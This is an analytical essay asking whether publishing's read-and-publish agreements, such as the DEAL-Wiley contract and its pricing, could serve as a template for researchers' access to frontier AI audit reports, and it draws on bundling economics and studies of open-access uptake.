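# Read-and-Publish Agreements as a Template for Researchers' Access to Frontier AI Audit Reports

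## How journals and AI audits are paid for, and who may read them

A read-and-publish agreement is a contract in which a university, or a group of universities, pays one publisher both to read its journals and to publish open-access articles in them. Such contracts have spread quickly since 2019. They replace libraries' payments for individual journals and authors' payments for individual articles with one negotiated deal. Independent evaluators have begun to write reports on the safety of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. They negotiate a separate contract with each AI company, and researchers who work for neither side often see little of what the evaluators found. Whether a similar agreement could open those reports to researchers depends a good deal on who pays and who reads in publishing and in AI auditing.

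### Paying for journals

The oldest arrangement is the subscription. A library pays for a journal, and everyone at its university then reads it at no charge. People elsewhere need another way in, and STM's *Methodology & Notes* lists the usual ones, such as paying for the single article, getting a copy from the author or borrowing through a library. Universities in poorer countries may also get cheap or free subscriptions through schemes such as Research4Life. (STM is the trade association of scientific, technical and medical publishers. It has an interest in the subject, though it takes its counts from Scopus, a large database of publications.)

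Open access removes the charge for reading, so publishers need another source of income. Commercial publishers mostly rely on the article processing charge (APC), a fee for making one article free to read, which can run to several thousand dollars. The author may pay it, or the author's university or funder. Some journals are fully open access, while hybrid journals charge for subscriptions but will open a single article, usually for a fee. A hybrid journal can therefore charge the same university twice, through the library's subscription and through an author's APC. *Big Deal cancellations and scholarly publishing* (Hare, Mongeon and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 13 academics and doctoral students at three Canadian universities, whose complaints about publishers included "double-dipping".

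*Estimating global article processing charges paid to 14 publishers for open access* (Matthias, Schares and colleagues, 2026) puts the total paid in these charges at $0.9 billion in 2019 and $3.7 billion in 2025, both in 2025 dollars. These estimates are list prices multiplied by numbers of articles, so they leave out discounts, waivers and the effect of read-and-publish agreements. Better data would be hard to get, because universities and publishers rarely make their contract terms and invoices public. According to STM's *OA Dashboard*, 44% of the 4.2 million articles, reviews and conference papers published in 2025 were immediately free to read in their final form. Another 6% were free by some other route, such as a manuscript in a university repository, and the remaining half required a subscription.

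Publishers began selling their electronic journals in bulk in the mid-1990s, well before open access became common. Frazier (2001) named this kind of contract the "Big Deal" in *The Librarians' Dilemma*. The library bought electronic access to all of a publisher's journals for roughly what it already paid, plus an increment. The contract capped price rises for some years, and in exchange the library could no longer cancel individual titles.

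Libraries had sensible reasons to sign. Small ones got a collection they could never have assembled title by title, and, as Hare and colleagues note, librarians had fewer licences and platforms to manage. Frazier, who directed the libraries of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, still told his colleagues not to sign. He argued that each library gains something by signing but libraries as a whole lose the power to refuse a price, as in the prisoner's dilemma, where each player's rational choice leaves both players worse off. He could point to a logic programming journal whose editors and authors had left Elsevier for Cambridge University Press. Libraries with a Big Deal had to keep paying for the title that the editors and authors had abandoned. Subscription costs did later outgrow library budgets, and libraries have increasingly cancelled their Big Deals.

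Libraries also buy together through consortia, groups of institutions that negotiate and sign as one buyer. Sweden's national library has negotiated for one, Bibsam, since 1996. The National Library of Sweden, in *Bibsam Consortium*, reports 96 institutions and a turnover of about €60 million in 2024, 70% of it from the ten largest universities. Bibsam is not a legal entity. Each institution is a party to the contract and gives the National Librarian a power of attorney to sign on its behalf. The buyer is therefore a known list of institutions, each with a budget and someone entitled to commit it.

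Under a read-and-publish agreement, a consortium or a single university pays one publisher a negotiated price, its members read the journals, and its authors publish openly without an invoice for each article. STM says the agreements are attractive because the researcher faces no transaction cost. They belong to a wider family of contracts meant to move subscription money to open access publishing, known as transformative agreements (transitional agreements in the UK). According to STM's *Gold OA continues to drive open access growth as the market matures*, transformative agreements opened more than 338,000 publications in 2025. Researchers take no part in the negotiations and may not know that they happen. One doctoral student whom Hare and colleagues interviewed admitted having no idea what access to a journal costs.

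### Developers, evaluators and outside researchers

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines frontier AI as general-purpose models and systems no more than a year behind the state of the art. A frontier developer is a company that builds them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. An evaluator is an outside organisation that examines a developer's models or safety practices and reports on them. Some are non-profits, such as METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), and some are government bodies, such as the UK's AI Security Institute.

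Evaluators do several kinds of work. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of frontier developers, distinguishes checking the developer's own tests and reasoning, testing the model with the evaluator's own methods, and providing expertise that the developer lacks, for instance in biosecurity. Work of the last kind goes into the developer's internal assessments and need not produce anything an outsider would recognise as a report. Much of the other work can only loosely be called auditing. Brundage and colleagues, who argue for a full auditing profession, wrote that auditing in their sense did not yet exist at the end of 2025, although they counted one METR review among the first examples of its most basic level.

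The third party is the outside researcher, who wants to read and use an audit report but works for neither the developer nor the evaluator. The terminology is confusing because people in the field also call evaluators "external" and "third-party". METR, for example, is external to Anthropic, but it signs nondisclosure agreements with Anthropic and reads documents that a university researcher never sees.

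A case from 2026 shows all three positions. In February, Anthropic published a Risk Report, part of which argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable one, posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. The argument relied mainly on a survey of 16 Anthropic staff. METR reviewed it, and Anthropic gave METR a non-public supplement containing the survey questions, some results of internal monitoring and an internal review of the report. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion, partly because of other evidence such as its own tests of the model, but found the evidence in the report inadequate to establish it. An outside researcher who doubts METR's criticism of the survey can read that criticism but not the supplement, which is available only to the two parties that signed the agreement.

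AI audits have no equivalent of the journal subscription. Outside researchers do not normally pay to read an audit report, and the cost falls on the developer or on whoever funds the evaluator. Brundage and colleagues report that evaluators depend on developers' goodwill for access and sometimes for funding, and they want the field to find alternatives before it grows much further. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) scored 20 evaluation reports on frontier systems, some by developers and some by evaluators, for how much context they gave. Seventeen included nothing about how the auditors were selected or what they earned from the work. The sample ends in February 2025, so practice may have improved since.

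### Reading a report and testing a model

Most of the literature on "researcher access" in AI is about access to models rather than audit reports. Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured access for third-party research on frontier AI models*, asked how much access to a model an outside researcher needs to study it. RUSI's *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* recommends that everyone adopt the standard names for the levels of access. With black-box access, a person can only send the model inputs and read its outputs. White-box access lets them inspect its internal workings, and grey-box access lies in between.

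A researcher with generous access to a model can run new experiments on it but still not know what an evaluator concluded about the company's safeguards, or which internal documents the evaluator relied on. The full audit report provides that information, though its readers may be unable to rerun the tests. A developer that opens a model worries about its misuse or theft, whereas the risk of sharing a report is that readers could learn trade secrets or weaknesses in the safeguards.

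### From the full report to a line in a system card

An evaluation can reach readers in several forms, the fullest of which is the evaluator's complete written findings. Brundage and colleagues think these findings should state the scope of the work, the level of confidence it supports, the conclusions and the reasoning behind them, and recommendations, in enough detail that another auditor with the same access could reproduce the key steps. They think this version should go to the company's board and relevant executives, and in some cases to regulators.

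A redacted report is one with its confidential passages removed. If the cuts are marked, readers can at least see where the argument is incomplete. An evaluator who has read both versions can also tell the public whether the cuts were reasonable, as METR did in 2025 for a pilot risk report by Anthropic. Those redactions were to Anthropic's own report, not to METR's review of it. A developer's risk report is the company's account of itself, and it becomes part of an audit only when somebody independent examines it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* notes that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a role in the company's governance, can now demand an outside audit of the company's risk reports but had not asked for one.

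Readers of a summary cannot see what was left out of the full document. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the company publish the summary with a statement from the auditor that it is fair. But whoever writes it, a summary describes a single point in an exchange that may still be going on. METR's summary of its original review of the February report lists a significant issue with how Anthropic presented its evidence, which was that Anthropic had counted one missing survey answer as a negative answer. METR wrote its updated *Review* expecting Anthropic to correct this, and the updated executive summary lists no issue with the presentation. Someone who read only that summary would learn of the original problem only from a footnote. METR published both reviews in full, with an appendix on the differences, and advised readers to start with the original.

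The least detailed form of disclosure is a paragraph in a system card, which a developer publishes with a new model to describe its tests and risks. The developer writes the card and chooses which of the evaluator's findings to include. According to Brundage and colleagues, system cards sometimes mention outside evaluators only in general terms, often omit the methods, and in some cases do not name the evaluator, so researchers don't know whom to contact.

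Even a complete audit report may rest on evidence that readers cannot see. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* was published without redactions, although Anthropic had the right to redact it or veto its publication. METR marks where non-public evidence shaped its conclusions, but readers have to trust METR about what that evidence contains.

### The argument in four premises

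A bundled access agreement would apply the publishing model to AI by giving many researchers access to several developers' audit reports under one contract. This arrangement is hypothetical, and nobody appears to have proposed it under any name. The closest existing proposals address related problems. Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) recommends that an independent intermediary run an access programme for researchers, but the programme would cover models rather than audit reports. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms for audit contracts, but those contracts are between the developer and the evaluator and don't include the reports' readers.

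The case for a bundled access agreement rests on four premises.

1. Case-by-case negotiation is what keeps audit reports from outside researchers. Evaluators do work under individually negotiated, confidential contracts. The premise adds that this is the obstacle, as opposed to, say, a developer's settled wish to keep certain findings private.
2. Agreements made once for many parties cut that burden and widen access. This is a claim about what happened in publishing, where there are now years of contracts and article counts to check it against.
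3. The parties and incentives in AI are similar enough to those in publishing. A publisher makes its living from people who want to read its journals or appear in them. The comparison needs developers and evaluators to have some comparable reason to let one more person read an audit report.
4. An AI version could avoid the cost and fragmentation problems that publishing ran into. Fragmentation here means a patchwork of separate deals on different terms, with some institutions and some publishers left outside all of them.

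The first premise matters more than the fourth. If the first is false, a bundled agreement would fix little, because a developer that does not want a finding read can refuse one joint contract as easily as fifty separate requests. The agreement might still be worth having if only the fourth is false, though at a higher price or with patchy coverage.

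## What a read-and-publish agreement contains and how it is priced

Read-and-publish agreements grew out of attempts to stop universities paying twice. In 2012 Britain's Finch Report favoured open access funded by APCs. Around the same time publishers began trying "offsetting", which meant returning some money to a subscriber according to how much its authors had published openly in their journals. *Scoping Review of Transformative Agreement Research* (Riegelman and Langham-Putrow, 2025) mentions a 2012 Royal Society of Chemistry programme as an early experiment. Many people count a 2014 deal between the physics publisher IOP Publishing and a group of Austrian institutions as the first official offsetting agreement.

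Offsetting left two bills in place and used one to reduce the other. Later contracts combined them, and Springer offered some of the earliest under the name "Springer Compact". In 2015 librarians at the Max Planck Digital Library in Germany extended the idea to all of scholarly publishing, arguing in a white paper that the money already in the system was enough to move it from paying to read to paying to publish. In January 2019 Projekt DEAL, a consortium of German institutions, announced a contract with Wiley, the largest of its kind up to then.

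Strictly speaking, the DEAL contract is a publish-and-read agreement. Riegelman and Langham-Putrow define a read-and-publish agreement as one where the institution pays separate amounts for reading and publishing, and a publish-and-read agreement as one where it pays only for publishing and the fee includes reading. HRK, the German Rectors' Conference, which leads DEAL, says reading access comes at no additional cost. The difference matters most to an institution whose staff read a great deal and publish little, because it would pay the publisher almost nothing under a pure publish-and-read price. Butler, Dawson and colleagues (2026) complain in *Tangled Terms* that some librarians and publishers give the two labels distinct meanings while others treat them as synonyms for "transformative agreement", and that contract terms vary widely whatever the label.

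### Inside the 2019 contract

The Wiley contract, Projekt DEAL's *Publish and Access Agreement* (2019), is a good example because the parties published it in full. Its signatories are Wiley's German company and MPDL Services, a company attached to the Max Planck Society that acts for nearly 700 mostly public institutions. MPDL Services signed the contract and owed the money, and each institution then joined with a sign-up letter. In Sweden's Bibsam consortium, by contrast, each institution is a party.

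A member institution had to return the letter before anyone there could read Wiley's journals under the contract, though existing subscribers had a few months' grace. Its authors could publish openly under the contract even if it had not returned the letter. DEAL could also have Wiley cut off reading at an institution that failed to pay its share, but DEAL promised to do nothing that would discourage authors there from publishing with Wiley. This promise makes sense because Wiley earned its money per article.

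Universities, research institutes and libraries were eligible to join, and an advisory board drawn from both sides could rule out others, such as corporations. The contract covered a member institution's staff, students, visiting researchers, registered library users and contractors, but not its alumni, and set no limit on how many people could read at once. A library could also let members of the public read, but only at designated terminals on its premises.

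What people could do depended on the type of journal:

- In hybrid journals, of which Wiley had more than 1,400, members could read everything and their authors could publish openly under the per-article fee.
- In fully open access journals, where there was nothing to pay for reading, DEAL got 20% off the list price of the APC.
- In journals sold only by subscription, members could read but authors had no open option.

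Reading rights generally went back to 1997. Members kept permanent access to this material after the contract ended, so they would lose access only to new issues if a renewal failed.

An article qualified if it was primary research or a review and its corresponding author, who handles the submission and correspondence with the journal, belonged to a member institution. Letters and editorials did not qualify. Eligibility can be unclear when a paper has several corresponding authors or authors with several employers. If good-faith discussion did not settle which institution an article belonged to, the contract provided for a random draw.

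The publisher's system recognises an eligible author by network address, email domain or the institution chosen from a standard list. Someone who picks the wrong entry from the list may never see the open access option. For hybrid journals, the 2019 contract made open publication the default and had eligibility checked at acceptance. While production continued, an administrator at DEAL or the university confirmed that the article was eligible, and had to tell Wiley if this would take more than five working days. If the system missed an eligible article, DEAL could ask Wiley to make it open access after publication.

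The process still involves a person at the library. TU Clausthal University Library's *The DEAL contract with Wiley* explains what authors at this German university do for online-only journals under the current contract. The author ticks a box to say that the institution has an agreement and enters a code, and the library then receives a request to approve. The contract removed the price negotiation and the invoice for each article, but somebody still has to check that it covers the author.

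The agreement contains two different licences. The open articles carry a Creative Commons licence, which lets anyone read and share them, and the authors keep their copyright. DEAL preferred CC BY, which permits any reuse with credit, so Wiley listed it first where the journal offered it, but authors could choose another licence or decline open access. The reading licence is much narrower. A member's staff may download single articles for their own research, send one to a colleague and quote briefly from it, but they may not distribute articles systematically or put them in a repository. A licence for outside researchers to read audit reports would resemble the reading licence, since a developer willing to grant a Creative Commons licence could simply publish the report.

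The wording of an agreement has some effect on how articles are published. *Open Access Licences and Open Metadata in Transformative Agreements* (Dörner, 2026) compares 13 German contracts with the records of nearly 250,000 articles. Every open article had a CC BY licence under the contracts with Optica and Trans Tech Publications, which required it. Under the contracts with Elsevier, Wiley and the Royal Society of Chemistry, which only preferred CC BY, some open articles always carried a different licence. De Gruyter's contracts also required CC BY, but some of its articles appeared under a more restrictive licence. Trans Tech had agreed to record who funded the research if the author requested it, but Dörner found no funding information. This is a small set of contracts from one country, but it is a warning against making disclosure in audit contracts an option on request.

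The contract's initial term was three years, from January 2019 to December 2021. The parties were to start discussing renewal in the first quarter of the last year. If they had not agreed by 1 December, the contract would be extended automatically by a year unless one of them objected. They extended it twice, to the end of 2023. Either side could leave over a breach the other failed to fix, or if the agreement seriously harmed its business and renegotiation failed. Wiley, but not DEAL, could also leave without giving a reason on six months' notice.

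The successor contract with Wiley runs from 2024 to 2028. According to the DEAL Consortium's *2nd DEAL Agreement with Wiley (2024-2028)*, about 1,000 institutions are eligible, and some 500 were taking part in the first contract. Institutions must opt in to the new one.

### The fee, and who pays when output rises

From July 2019, DEAL paid €2,750 for each article that Wiley's hybrid journals accepted from its members' authors. The parties forecast 9,500 such articles a year, so DEAL paid an advance of €26,125,000 for 2020, which was later adjusted to the actual count. DEAL had paid €12,512,067 for reading access alone in the first half of 2019, before open publishing in hybrid journals began, and it paid an advance of €13,062,500 for the second half. The two amounts are close although only the second covered open publishing, which suggests that the parties chose a price per article that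 would keep Wiley's income about the same. DEAL also paid €2 million on signing, partly for permanent rights to older material.

Suppose that researchers at a smaller group of universities normally publish 1,000 articles a year with Wiley. The table shows the group's bill at three levels of output. The last column shows the cost per article if the group had instead agreed a fixed price of €2.75 million with no limit on articles.

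| Articles in the year | €2,750 per article | €2,750 per article, with a floor of 1,000 | Fixed price of €2.75 million: cost per article |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | €2,200,000 | €2,750,000 | €3,438 |
| 1,000 | €2,750,000 | €2,750,000 | €2,750 |
| 1,200 | €3,300,000 | €3,300,000 | €2,292 |

With a per-article fee, the buyer bears the risk of rising output. If the group's researchers write 20% more articles, its libraries owe 20% more, even though the libraries have no say in how much researchers write. A simple per-article fee would at least lower the bill when output fell. The actual contract had a floor, which is why the table's third column matters. Wiley and DEAL set a baseline by doubling the article count from the second half of 2019, and DEAL paid for that many articles even if output in 2020 or 2021 was lower. The contract had no ceiling, so the publisher gained from growth in output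 and was protected against a fall below the baseline.

The contract counted every eligible article, whether or not it was open, so authors who declined open access did not reduce the bill. Making a closed article open therefore cost Projekt DEAL nothing extra, and the bill rose only when its researchers published more articles. The 2024 contract between DEAL and Wiley records a rise in open hybrid articles from 580 to 8,750. It also replaced the single fee with three, of €3,150, €2,700 and €2,200, depending on the journal. A thousand articles can now cost anywhere from €2.2 million to €3.15 million, so the buyer bears the risk that its researchers choose more expensive journals as well as the risk that they publish more.

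Many other agreements limit the risk with a cap, a fixed number of articles that authors can publish openly without an APC. A capped agreement costs the consortium less but moves some of the risk to individual authors. Riise, Schmidt and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reflections on transformative agreements* that the waiver usually takes effect only when the journal accepts the article, so an author who submits in March can't know whether any of the quota will be left when peer review ends in the autumn. If the group above had a cap of 1,000 and produced 1,200 articles, the last 200 authors would have to find the money for an APC or publish behind the paywall. Wiley's average hybrid APC was about $3,450 in 2021. Publishing behind the paywall doesn't help an author whose funder requires open access, and some of those funders, including the EU's Horizon Europe programme, don't pay for publishing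 in hybrid journals.

This fee has no obvious counterpart in AI auditing. A university pays per article because its own staff write the articles and want them read. Outside researchers do not write audit reports, so they would be buying only the reading half of the agreement. The developer, the evaluator or a third party such as a foundation would have to pay any charge per published report. Whoever paid would take on the same risk as DEAL, since a developer that released models more often would generate more reports and a bigger bill.

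### One publisher at a time

A read-and-publish agreement normally covers many journals and many institutions but only one publisher. The DEAL Consortium (2023) has a mandate to reach agreements with the three largest commercial publishers, and it has done so through separate contracts. The first Wiley contract began in January 2019, Springer Nature's in January 2020 and Elsevier's in September 2023. Each of the 13 contracts that Dörner studied is with a single publisher, and together they cover eight publishers.

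DEAL's separate contracts resemble each other. In 2020 it put €26,125,000 into a prepaid fund for Springer Nature, exactly the advance it owed Wiley for that year. It also agreed a fee per article with Elsevier, in a contract that ends on the same day in 2028 as the current Wiley one. A determined buyer can evidently use the same model with several publishers. But DEAL took more than four years to get from its first publisher to its third, and the contracts don't cover articles that German researchers publish elsewhere.

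In these agreements, the buyers negotiated together but each seller negotiated separately. The equivalent in AI would be one contract giving several hundred universities access to reports on Anthropic's models, with separate contracts for OpenAI and Google DeepMind. A single agreement covering several developers would go further than this model. The DEAL contracts are good evidence that hundreds of universities can act as one buyer, but they offer no evidence that rival companies would accept common terms, let alone a common price.

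The rights to an audit report are also more complicated than those to a journal article. Wiley could guarantee its right to supply everything on its platform because authors and scholarly societies had already signed over the necessary rights. The evaluator writes the findings of an audit report, but the developer controls the confidential material in them. METR, for example, could not have promised a consortium of universities access to its review of Anthropic's risk report, because Anthropic could have vetoed publication. So even a contract with one developer may need two parties on the selling side.

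### Why a seller would bundle

The reading half of these agreements descends from the Big Deal, and economists have a good account of why a publisher would want to sell journals that way. In an example with two libraries and two journals, library A values the first journal at 100 and the second at 20, while library B values the first at 20 and the second at 100.

| | Journal 1 | Journal 2 | Both together |
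|---|---|---|---|
| Library A | 100 | 20 | 120 |
| Library B | 20 | 100 | 120 |

If the publisher sells the journals singly, its best price is 100 each. Each library buys the journal it values more, and revenue is 200. (At 20 each, both libraries would buy both journals, but revenue would be only 80.) If the publisher sells the journals only as a pair, at 120, both libraries buy the pair and revenue is 240. Readers at each library gain a second journal, but the publisher keeps the whole extra 40, because the libraries pay exactly what the journals are worth to them in either case.

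The example works out neatly because the two libraries have opposite tastes. *Bundling Information Goods* (Bakos and Brynjolfsson, 1999) showed that large bundles don't need opposite tastes, only valuations of the different goods that are independent of each other. A seller cannot easily guess what a given library would pay for a given journal. Over hundreds of journals, though, the high and low valuations average out, so most libraries value the whole collection at a similar amount per title, and the seller can charge close to that amount without losing many of them. Suppose buyers' valuations of each good are spread evenly between zero and some maximum. A seller of single goods earns the most by charging half the maximum, and takes in half of what the goods are worth to all buyers. With a bundle of 100 such goods, it can take in at least 79%. As the bundle grows, the value lost when buyers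 go without shrinks towards zero, and so does the buyers' share of the benefit.

This result holds only if another copy costs the seller next to nothing. In the example above, the bundle loses its advantage once each copy costs more than 20, which is what the less interested library would pay. At a cost of 30, single sales leave a profit of 140 and the bundle leaves 120, because the publisher spends 30 to deliver something worth 20. Bakos and Brynjolfsson calculate how high the cost can go before large bundles lose their advantage. The limit is 41% of the maximum valuation if valuations are evenly spread, but drops to 0.41% if 99% of buyers have no use for any given item.

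Audit reports look much more like the second case, since few researchers would read them closely. Sending a PDF is free, but each reader adds a cost if the developer has to vet them, prepare a redacted version or accept some chance of a leak, and even a small cost would exceed a limit that low. A leaked description of a weakness in a model's safeguards could do harm that no subscription fee would cover, whereas a leaked journal article loses the publisher a few sales at most.

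The gain from bundling also depends on how valuations differ between libraries. If library A valued both journals at 100 and library B valued both at 20, bundling would gain the publisher nothing, and B would still be priced out. Bakos and Brynjolfsson's remedy is to charge different groups of buyers different prices, and publishers did this with the Big Deal. *Exclusion or Efficient Pricing?* (Edlin and Rubinfeld, 2004) works through an example based on Elsevier's terms at the time, with a set of mathematics journals that cost $100,000 at list price. A college that already took $10,000 worth of them could have electronic access to the full set for $23,500. A university that already took $90,000 worth paid $91,500 for the same access. The publisher used each library's past spending to estimate what it would pay. This method has the benefit of bringing in small institutions, but it needs a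 record of past purchases, which doesn't exist for audit reports because nobody has been buying them.

Edlin and Rubinfeld worried most about the bundle's effect on new publishers. The *Journal of Economic Theory* listed at $2,070 a year, but a library with a Big Deal might save only $207 by cancelling it. Replacing it with an equally good rival at $300 would therefore have increased the library's spending. They did not decide whether this harm outweighed the wider access. Both had some stake in the matter, since Edlin had co-founded a competing electronic publisher and Rubinfeld had edited an Elsevier journal for 15 years, but the arithmetic is right regardless. A small evaluator outside a large bundle of audit reports could face the same problem as the new journal if the bundle had already used up the available money.

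Bakos and Brynjolfsson's basic model, like the DEAL contracts, has one seller. If the two journals in the example belonged to rival publishers, each publisher would earn 100 by selling alone and could earn 120 by selling a bundle and splitting the proceeds equally. But they would first have to agree on a joint price and on how to divide the money.

All of this also assumes that the seller wants to sell. A publisher is already willing to sell to readers individually, and bundling helps it earn more from them when it doesn't know what each would pay. Frontier developers do not sell audit reports, and the amount a few hundred researchers could pay would be trivial next to the developers' other income, so better pricing would give them little reason to start.

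## What the agreements did to open access publishing

In *Estimating transformative agreement impact on hybrid open access*, Jahn (2025) found that the open share of articles in more than 13,000 hybrid journals covered by transformative agreements rose from 6.4% in 2019 to 19% in 2023. Authors whose institutions had an agreement wrote between 61% and 69% of the open articles in 2023, depending on the database and which author Jahn counted. These figures are the best support for the premise that a single agreement covering many parties widens access. But about four in five articles in these journals still required a subscription in 2023, and some authors with an agreement would have published openly without one.

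### What counts as uptake

Uptake is the share of eligible people who use an agreement. For articles, it is the number published openly under an agreement divided by the number eligible. Studies often report other ratios, which can behave quite differently. Suppose a group of hybrid journals publishes 1,000 articles in a year. Authors with an agreement write 200 of them and publish 150 of those openly. Other authors write the remaining 800 and publish 100 openly.

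| Measure | Calculation | Result | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open share | 250 open articles out of 1,000 | 25% | Whether an agreement had anything to do with it |
| Agreement share | 150 of the 250 open articles | 60% | Eligible authors who kept their articles closed |
| Uptake | 150 of the 200 eligible articles | 75% | Everyone who has no agreement |

Jahn reports open shares and agreement shares. Worldwide uptake is much harder to calculate because the number of eligible articles depends on caps and excluded article types, and public data on these are poor. High uptake can also mean little if the agreement covers few people. Counting institutions instead of articles gives a college that publishes five articles a year the same weight as a university that publishes five thousand.

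When applied to hybrid journals, these measures all leave out fully open ones. According to *On Diamond Open Access & Transformative Agreements*, fully open journals published 42% of research articles in 2023, and open articles in hybrid journals made up another 14%. If an agreement leads an author to move from a fully open journal to a hybrid one, uptake rises but the number of open articles stays the same. None of the measures includes the number of readers, which is what would matter for audit reports.

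### How Jahn linked articles to agreements

Outsiders can't see the invoices that would show which articles an agreement paid for. In *How open are hybrid journals included in transformative agreements?*, Jahn (2024) worked this out from public data for 2018 to 2022. Jahn started with a tool run by cOAlition S, a group of research funders, which lists the journals and institutions in each agreement. The lists covered 729 of the 869 agreements in the main public registry. The tool drops agreements when they expire, so Jahn combined four copies saved between July 2021 and December 2023.

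Jahn then removed the fully open journals and looked up the rest in Crossref, where publishers register their articles. Jahn counted an article as open if its Crossref record showed a Creative Commons licence, and found the first author's institution in OpenAlex, a free database of publications. If that institution belonged to an agreement that covered the journal at the time, Jahn attributed the open article to the agreement.

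This method identifies who was eligible to use an agreement, so it counts an article towards the agreement even if the researcher overlooked it and paid the APC from a grant. This raises the count, but missing data lower it, since about 10% of the articles had no institution listed for the first author. Jahn expects the method to undercount overall. De Jonge, Kramer and Sondervan, in *Tracking transformative agreements through open metadata*, tried a similar method on papers funded by the Dutch Research Council. Jahn reports that a check against the council's invoicing data confirmed most of the matches.

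The gap in the early years is a bigger problem. Agreements that ended before June 2021 are missing from the data, including Springer's early ones with the Max Planck Society and the Swedish and Finnish consortia. Articles made open access under those contracts are counted as open for some other reason. The agreement share for 2018 is therefore too low, and its later growth looks steeper than it was.

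Of the 12,857 hybrid journals in the 2024 study, 11,189 published at least one open article during the five years. These journals published 8,146,958 articles, of which 742,369 (9.1%) were open. The open share rose from 4.3% in 2018 to 15% in 2022. Authors eligible under an agreement wrote 328,957 of the open articles, or 44%. In 2022, they wrote 143,615 of the 249,511 open articles published that year, or 58%.

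For the follow-up on 2019 to 2023, Jahn repeated the analysis with Scopus and Web of Science, two commercial databases. All three sources put the open share in 2023 at 19% or 20%. Web of Science gives a much higher figure for 2019, 11%, mainly because it counts Elsevier articles that became free only after a delay. The choice of database therefore affects the apparent speed of the rise more than the 2023 share. Using the corresponding author instead of the first author raised the agreement share by one percentage point.

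Newer figures cover less. Dörner counted 1,644 agreements in the registry in April 2026, nearly twice as many as at the end of 2023. STM gives a total for 2025 but no count of eligible articles, so uptake can't be calculated from it. Repeating Jahn's method for recent years would also be harder, because OpenAlex now has far fewer records of authors' institutions.

### Large differences behind the average

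The share of articles in hybrid journals that are open access varies widely between publishers, fields and countries. The table gives figures from Jahn's 2024 study.

| | 2018 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| **Publisher** | | |
| Wiley | 5.9% | 26% |
| Springer Nature | 8.4% | 18% |
| Elsevier | 3.3% | 10% |
| **Field** | | |
| Social sciences and humanities | 6.4% | 23% |
| Life sciences | 7.6% | 18% |
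| Health sciences | 5.3% | 16% |
| Physical sciences | 4.5% | 12% |
| **Country** | | |
| Sweden | 24% | 78% |
| Netherlands | 27% | 67% |

Elsevier, Springer Nature and Wiley published 63% of the articles in these journals between 2018 and 2022, and 74% of the open articles that Jahn attributed to agreements. Consortia deliberately went to the largest publishers first, because a few contracts with them cover a large part of a country's research. Elsevier was slower to sign. It published about a third of all the articles but only 18% of those opened under agreements, while Springer Nature published 16% of all the articles and 30% of those opened under agreements. By 2023 Wiley's open share had passed 30%, and Elsevier's was 13% to 15%.

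The differences between fields partly reflect where the authors live. Rich countries are the ones with agreements, and social science journals have many authors there, particularly when a national society owns the journal or its subject is regional. Authors in OECD countries, which are mostly rich, wrote 94% of the articles opened under agreements between 2018 and 2022. In the BRICS countries (Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa), the open share rose only from 1.6% to 3.7%. South Africa has become an exception since its library consortium began signing with major publishers in 2022.

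China, the United States and India publish the most in hybrid journals, and all three make relatively little use of agreements. The BRICS countries' share of all articles in these journals grew from 23% to 31% between 2018 and 2022, and the growth was in closed articles. Even if every university in Europe signed an agreement, most articles in these journals would therefore still be behind a paywall.

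The agreements have also converted few journals to full open access. Libraries had hoped that hybrid journals would drop subscriptions as more of their articles became open, but Riise and colleagues found that Wiley converted only six of about 1,300 in 2023. Cambridge University Press did better, converting 41 of 406 in 2024, with another 79 due in 2025. Most publishers opened individual articles under the agreements but kept selling journal subscriptions.

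### Would authors have published openly anyway?

An agreement share of 60% can overstate the effect of agreements, because some eligible authors would have published openly anyway. In the example of 1,000 articles, authors without an agreement published 12.5% of their work openly. At that rate, 25 of the eligible authors' 200 articles would have been open without the agreement, so it added 125 of their 150 open articles. But eligible authors tend to work in richer countries, where more of them can pay an APC. If they would have published 40% openly without the agreement, it added only 70, though the agreement share would still be 60%.

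Open publishing also grew outside the agreements. Open articles that Jahn could not link to an agreement rose from 4.1% of all articles in these journals in 2018 to 6.3% in 2022. In the United States and Japan, most of the growth came from outside the agreements, presumably from APCs paid out of research funds. The share of articles linked to an agreement grew far more, from 0.2% to 8.6%, but part of that increase may come from authors who switched from paying an APC to using an agreement.

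In 2018 cOAlition S, a group of research funders that includes the European Commission, launched Plan S, a policy requiring immediate open access to the research they fund. The members stopped paying individual APCs in hybrid journals and agreed to support hybrid publishing only through transformative agreements, from 2021 to the end of 2024. Authors who had paid hybrid APCs from their grants now needed an agreement, which would raise the share of open articles published under agreements without adding any open articles. By most of Jahn's estimates, 2021 was also the first year that agreements accounted for a majority of open articles in hybrid journals.

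Simple before-and-after comparisons can't separate these influences. Members of Jisc, the British consortium, published 160 open articles with Springer in November 2015 and 270 a year later, after an agreement had begun. Pruschak (2024), in *Do Open Access Publishing Agreements Work?*, objects that universities choose whether to belong to Jisc, and that some joined because of the agreement. Their articles would increase the later count even if no author had changed behaviour. Figures from Springer Nature, which sells these agreements, have the same weakness. NISO's *Transformative Agreements as Driver of Open Access* (2024) repeats the publisher's statement that open publishing rose by up to 78% in some countries in an agreement's first year, a figure that reflects only the best results.

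Pruschak's own study is only indirect evidence. Among 33,440 articles in leading business journals from 2010 to 2019, those with authors from more countries were more often published open access in hybrid journals. Pruschak takes this as support for the agreements, since an international team is more likely to include someone eligible under one. However, such teams may simply have more money, and having authors from more institutions showed no reliable effect.

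A convincing study would compare authors who became covered by an agreement with similar authors who did not, over the same years. Both groups should work in the same fields under the same funder rules, and their shares of open access articles should have been changing at the same rate before the agreement began. If the open share then rose from 10% to 45% in the first group and from 10% to 20% in the second, the agreement's effect would be about 25 percentage points, because the first group's share would probably have risen 10 points without it. Researchers would also need to count free manuscripts in repositories, or they would credit the agreement with opening articles that would have been free to read anyway.

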